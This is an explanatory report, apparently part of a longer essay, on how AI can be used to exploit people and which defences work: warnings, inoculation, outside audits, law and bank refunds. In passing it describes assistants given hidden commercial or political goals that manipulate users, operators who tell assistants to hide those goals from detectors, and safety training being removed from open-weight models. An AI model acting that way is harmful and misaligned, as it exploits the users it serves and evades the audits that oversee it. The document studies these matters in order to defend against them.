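If fewer people can refuse a leader's orders, the leader's character matters more. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to place no value, or negative value, on other people's well-being. It estimates that at least 2% of people meet the criteria for psychopathy, and that a similar share meet the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. In an online personality survey, over 16% of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to suffer too. Respondents chose to take the survey, so the share may be different in the general population.

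If enough people have a chance at power, at least one of them is likely to have a given trait, even a rare one. With ten potential leaders and a rate of 2%, the chance that at least one has the trait is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If people with the trait pursued power so eagerly that they made up 6% of potential leaders, the chance would be about 46%. It is uncertain whether they do. Lists of cruel dictators can't settle the question because they leave out the malevolent people who failed, and the large review of dark traits and intelligence found no convincing evidence that people with such traits get ahead. *What is malevolence?* notes that the impulsiveness that often accompanies psychopathy should make it harder to win and keep power.

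Leaders who sincerely believe in their cause can still exploit people, and anyone looking for a cynic will miss them. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he came to power. Amy Carlson, who led a small American sect, usually believed that she was a deity called "Mother God", though she at least once told her followers in tears that she was an ordinary human.

A leader who is convinced of a mission, or who enjoys dominating others, also has more reason to make an arrangement permanent than someone who only wants to get rich. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than the sun disc Aten and had their names removed from monuments, but his successors restored the old religion after he died. People concerned about malevolent leaders fear that a similar ruler in the future could leave behind AI systems that keep enforcing his wishes. This is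 speculative, and the systems would have to keep their instructions unchanged for generations, with nobody able to switch them off.

### Why it might not last

Rivals and victims also have AI, but equal access to a model does not give people equal power to use it. An opposition party can use AI to organise, and a journalist can use it to search leaked files. The coup argument is weakest where many groups have systems of similar strength, which is why it depends so much on secret loyalties and exclusive access. But a protester with a chatbot cannot counter a camera network backed by police, a database of faces and the legal right to detain people. The companies in the Chinese study also began to export more, so the spread of AI can help other governments as well as their opponents.

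Digital operations leave records, which should make them more likely to be noticed. Prosecutors quote Chen's ledgers, and analysts could trace the disputed bitcoin through a public record of transactions, even though nobody knew who owned the wallets. Operators of influence campaigns have exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for their own paperwork. But records are most useful when somebody with power wants to read them. A government can keep detailed files on its own abuses for decades, as East Germany's did, if nobody outside can open them.

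Monopolies of influence don't always break within a lifetime. North Korea's government has controlled what its citizens can read and say since 1948. East Germany is the best example for those who argue that such monopolies eventually break. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

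The East German case supports both sides. Extensive surveillance did not save the government, partly because local commanders and officials chose not to use force. A government with automated forces might not have to rely on such people. The Chinese data could help to settle the narrower question of whether facial recognition reduces unrest permanently or only delays it. If protests return to the prefectures with the most facial recognition as people learn to avoid the cameras, the technology will only have delayed unrest. If the gap in protests between those prefectures and the others is as large after ten years as it was after one quarter, the case for lasting entrenchment will be much stronger.

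## Which defences work, and at which step

Few remedies remain once a victim's money is abroad or an operator has bribed the officials who could act. Earlier defences can make victims harder to find, weaken the operator's influence over them, or delay the payment. Researchers have measured the effects of warnings and bank rules fairly well, but they have much less evidence on the other defences.

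### Before contact

Patrice Runner's company and its associates had to stop selling the names of people who had answered their letters. Privacy laws that restrict the sale of personal data more broadly also make lists of likely victims harder to buy, but a language model can still infer someone's age and income from public posts. No study seems to have measured how much fraud these restrictions prevent.

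Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive by checking who opens them. In the earlier invented example, one person in 1,000 is viable and pays $2,000, so an operator breaks even when each lead costs $2. Suppose an AI system handles a lead for 20 cents and each account costs $20, which is Socure's estimate of the cost of defeating an online identity check. If an account approaches n people before the platform closes it, the fraud loses money when:

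$0.20 + $20 / n > $2, or n ≤ 11

An account that lasts for 1,000 approaches adds only 2 cents to the cost of each lead. Identity checks therefore achieve little unless the platform also closes fake accounts very quickly.

AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests. In the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, models whose safety training had been undone gave ready-to-use material about four times as often as the average for all models. This suggests that safety training blocks at least three-quarters of the most useful help. It doesn't block the translations and friendly messages that scam compounds mostly want. Companies can also close the accounts of operators they catch. But an operator who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no account to close and can remove the safety training.

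A new Minnesota law instead bans a type of tool, "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, considers such apps harmful but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Even if the law survives, it cannot remove image generators that people have already downloaded.

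### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their political views. In one experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions.

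The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%) and did not measurably reduce their trust in AI in general. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue, but this made no clear difference. In the earlier experiments on savings plans and sponsored books, people hardly reacted when they learned that a chatbot had a commercial interest. Since the extra detail made no clear difference here, a lack of detail is probably not why those commercial warnings failed. People may be warier of political persuasion than of commercial persuasion.

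The true reduction could be smaller or larger than half. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warning lowered opinion change by 2.1 points, which would be a reduction of only a quarter. This differs from the estimate of half because opinions moved much more on some topics than on others, and the two calculations weight the topics differently. However, some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. The model argued against people's existing views, and people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. A warning could not prevent that, so it may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion.

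A warning can also make people reject accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to be truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale in this group, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no message:

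1 − 0.86 / 1.20 ≈ 28% less persuasion

People who had read the message wrote and argued more, and they trusted AI slightly less afterwards. A group leader could use such a message to discredit any chatbot that might contradict him. His followers would then lose a possible source of dissent, and even one dissenter makes it much easier for others to disagree.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. It reports that the lesson made them less susceptible to persuasive AI. But neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement, so it is unclear what the lesson taught them.

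Orchinik and Rand's participants saw the warning just before they talked to the model. An operator with a hidden aim will not warn users, so the warning would have to come from a school, a browser or a platform, perhaps weeks before the conversation.

### Practising on weak examples

*Inoculation* shows people a weak example of a misleading technique and explains how it works before they encounter it in real life. It can be a text, a video or a game such as Bad News, in which players spread invented misinformation.

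Critics argued that these games only make people more suspicious of everything. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players rejected more of the false headlines but also more of the true ones. Researchers separate suspicion from judgement with a measure of discrimination, d′:

d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

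Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose people accept 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84. If they accept 66% and 33% after playing, d′ is 0.85, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If they still accept 80% of the true headlines but only 33% of the false ones, d′ rises to 1.28.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Inoculation games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them generally more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that supporters of inoculation ran these experiments and published the analysis in reply to their critics. The analysis is much larger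 than the critics' evidence, but an independent team should repeat it.

The protection also fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for about a month. A text about climate misinformation had an immediate effect of 0.74 standard deviations, which fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of the Bad News game fell from 0.78 to 0.24 within nine days and was then no longer distinguishable from zero. People who remembered more of the lesson stayed better protected. Among people who reread the text after eight days, the effect was 0.48 at the end of the month, though chance could explain their advantage over people who read it once.

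A romance scammer may court someone for months, so the effect of a single lesson could mostly wear off before the first request for money. These experiments also tested misleading headlines and messages, which can't respond to someone's objections as a chatbot can.

### Auditing an assistant from outside

Users in the eight-week experiment with a hidden political aim only slightly noticed the persuasion, so users are poor auditors. An outside auditor could send an assistant the same questions every week and check whether its recommendations change. If each weekly test produced 50 replies, adding a commercial goal would raise the number promoting the operator's choice from about 7 to about 27, at the rates Jiang and colleagues found for freely available models.

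Monitoring an assistant for changes in behaviour would not reveal a goal it had from the first day, and a harmless software update could also change its behaviour. The auditor has to ask about the right subject and pose as both vulnerable and ordinary customers, because a model may treat them differently. Nobody seems to have measured how well such monitoring works on real companies' assistants.

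Jiang and colleagues tested a different method, which looks for exploitation in individual replies. Detectors that they trained for the purpose were right 79% of the time, compared with 62% at best for general-purpose models acting as judges. Half the replies in this test were exploitative, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Suppose the true share is 1% and the detector is right about 79% of both kinds of reply. Out of 10,000 replies, it correctly flags 79 and wrongly flags 2,079:

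79 / (79 + 2,079) ≈ 4%

A single flag is therefore very weak evidence, but an auditor can compare how often the detector flags different assistants. If an assistant exploits customers in 20% of its replies, the detector flags about 33% of all its replies, compared with 21% for a harmless assistant. A thousand test conversations would make that difference clear.

The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. When the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal, the detectors did barely better than chance at telling whether a sales push came from the operator or the model. Training them on several styles of instruction helped considerably.

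### What the law forbids an assistant to do

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit a weakness due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

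Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No authority seems to have announced a fine under either ban.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes many cases like those in the experiments. The airline's assistant exploited an economic weakness when it recommended a voucher to a customer short of money, but a court might not consider a loss of $270 significant. Frauds that take someone's savings would meet the requirement more easily, but they were already crimes. The bans may therefore matter most for legal businesses that cause large losses, for instance by steering people into bad investments.

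The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, and its open-source exemption does not apply to these bans. But European authorities have no practical way to collect a fine from a scam compound in Myanmar. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it offers limited protection against governments.

Some American states regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Both laws require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California lets injured users sue.

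Reminders that a chatbot is a machine may not do much against persuasion, because participants in several experiments knew they were talking to one and still changed their minds. Neither law specifically forbids the guilt-inducing farewells that researchers found in companion apps. A state can pursue a company that sells to its residents, but it cannot easily pursue an anonymous operator abroad or someone who runs an open-weight companion at home.

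### Delays and refunds at the bank

British payment firms can hold a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This power dates from 30 October 2024, according to the FCA, the country's financial regulator. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the purpose as giving banks time to "break the spell". Four days should be more than enough to expose a caller with a cloned voice, but a victim who has trusted a romance scammer for months may wait out the delay. There seems to be no separate estimate of how much fraud these delays prevent.

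Researchers have measured the effects of refunds much better. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious.

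Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examines the scheme's first year. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer personally. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all APP scam losses, including those the scheme does not cover. The value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

Under the scheme, sending firms recovered only 16% of eligible losses from fraudsters, so most of the refunds come from the firms themselves. The scheme can reduce fraud by giving firms a reason to stop transfers they would otherwise have to refund. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their transactions cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this could be chance, since unusually high figures tend to fall anyway. The scheme also covered the whole market at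 once, so the evaluators had no comparison group.

Some fraud may only have moved elsewhere. Losses on international transfers, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that came from scammers avoiding the scheme, the reduction in fraud would be:

£73 million − £39 million = £34 million a year

That is less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spend running the scheme. The calculation is pessimistic, because international fraud might have risen anyway and domestic fraud might have grown without the scheme. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but the evaluation's main figures already include many of them.

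The evaluation cannot yet show what happened to investment fraud, which includes most romance-baiting. Data from a company that represents victims suggest that victims may take up to 18 months on average to report this fraud, but the scheme's deadline is 13 months. Many could therefore miss it even if they paid by domestic transfer. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

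### Freezing a transfer

American victims can ask the FBI to help stop a transfer they have already sent. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how a specialist team passes the details to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the team did this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The rate works out to 61% for domestic transfers and 52% for international ones.

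Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from an older person in Missouri who was buying property. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money.

The 58% rate covers only cases that meet the team's criteria, so it doesn't show how effective freezes are overall. The amount the team froze was about 3% of all the losses reported to the FBI that year. Victims also have to act quickly, which is difficult if they still believe the scammer.

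Another FBI programme, Operation Level Up, looks for people caught in a cryptocurrency investment scam and warns them. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom had not realised they were being scammed. It referred 38 victims to specialists because they were at risk of suicide. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each, but the estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have paid.

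### A right that few customers use

Cooling-off rights let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, once the seller's pressure has worn off. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, found in 2014 that only about 1% of customers cancelled after receiving written notice of this right.

The right to cancel may be useful even if few customers use it, because most may have been satisfied and some sellers may behave better when customers can cancel. But few people read or understand the cancellation notices, and someone who still trusts the seller has no reason to cancel. If most victims of investment scams don't know they are victims until the FBI contacts them, a right that expires after a few days will rarely help them. It also depends on the seller obeying the law and being findable.

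### Removing images and helping people leave

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law. An FTC notice in the Hays Post (2026) also directs victims to StopNCII.org, a service for people whose intimate images others have shared. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to report platforms that miss the deadline. In May 2026 the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

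The law applies whether or not AI made the image, and it works even when nobody can identify the extortionist. It cannot remove copies from private phones, and a website abroad may ignore it. Quick removal could still reduce the harm an extortionist can threaten, and so how much a victim would be willing to pay. There are no good figures yet on how many images the law has removed or whether it has reduced extortion.

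Victims who look for help may be exploited again. The FTC (2026) has sued Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to sextortion victims, alleging that it misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

There is less evidence on how to help someone leave a controlling group or a chatbot they depend on. The experiment that blocked AI assistants for two weeks is a poor guide, because few participants used ChatGPT for companionship. People who have lost contact with friends, as Lawrence Ray's victims had, may need somewhere to live and someone to talk to before they can leave.

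### Operators who are hard to reach

The table shows which defences still work when an operator avoids AI companies or their home country's authorities.

| Defence | Operator runs an open-weight model | Operator is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling personal data | Partly works, but the model can still read public posts | Weak if foreign sellers have the data |
| Account checks by platforms | Works | Works while the operator needs the platform |
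| Refusals and bans by AI companies | Fails | Works if the operator uses their models |
| Warnings and inoculation | Works | Works |
| Outside audits | Works if the auditor can talk to the assistant | Can expose the operator but not punish them |
| EU bans and state chatbot laws | Can apply, but the operator is harder to identify | Hard to enforce |
| Bank delays and refunds | Works | Works for domestic transfers, even if a foreign scammer is behind them |
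| FBI freezes | Works | Works less often, and needs a foreign bank to cooperate |
| Cooling-off rights | Works only against a seller who obeys the law | Usually fails |
| Image removal | Works | Works on platforms that comply |

The most robust defences prepare the victim or control something the operator needs, such as an account or a bank transfer, so they do not depend on controlling the AI model. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to block because a transfer to a scammer's own wallet involves no receiving bank that could refuse it. A government that exploits its own citizens may control the banks, platforms and courts, leaving those citizens mainly with warnings and help from abroad.

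Many victims buy cryptocurrency through an exchange before they send it to a scammer, so the exchange could intervene. Britain could test whether exchanges would do so if they had to share the cost of refunds, as receiving banks do now. If exchanges then stopped many more scam payments and losses did not rise elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that making firms pay for fraud prevents it.
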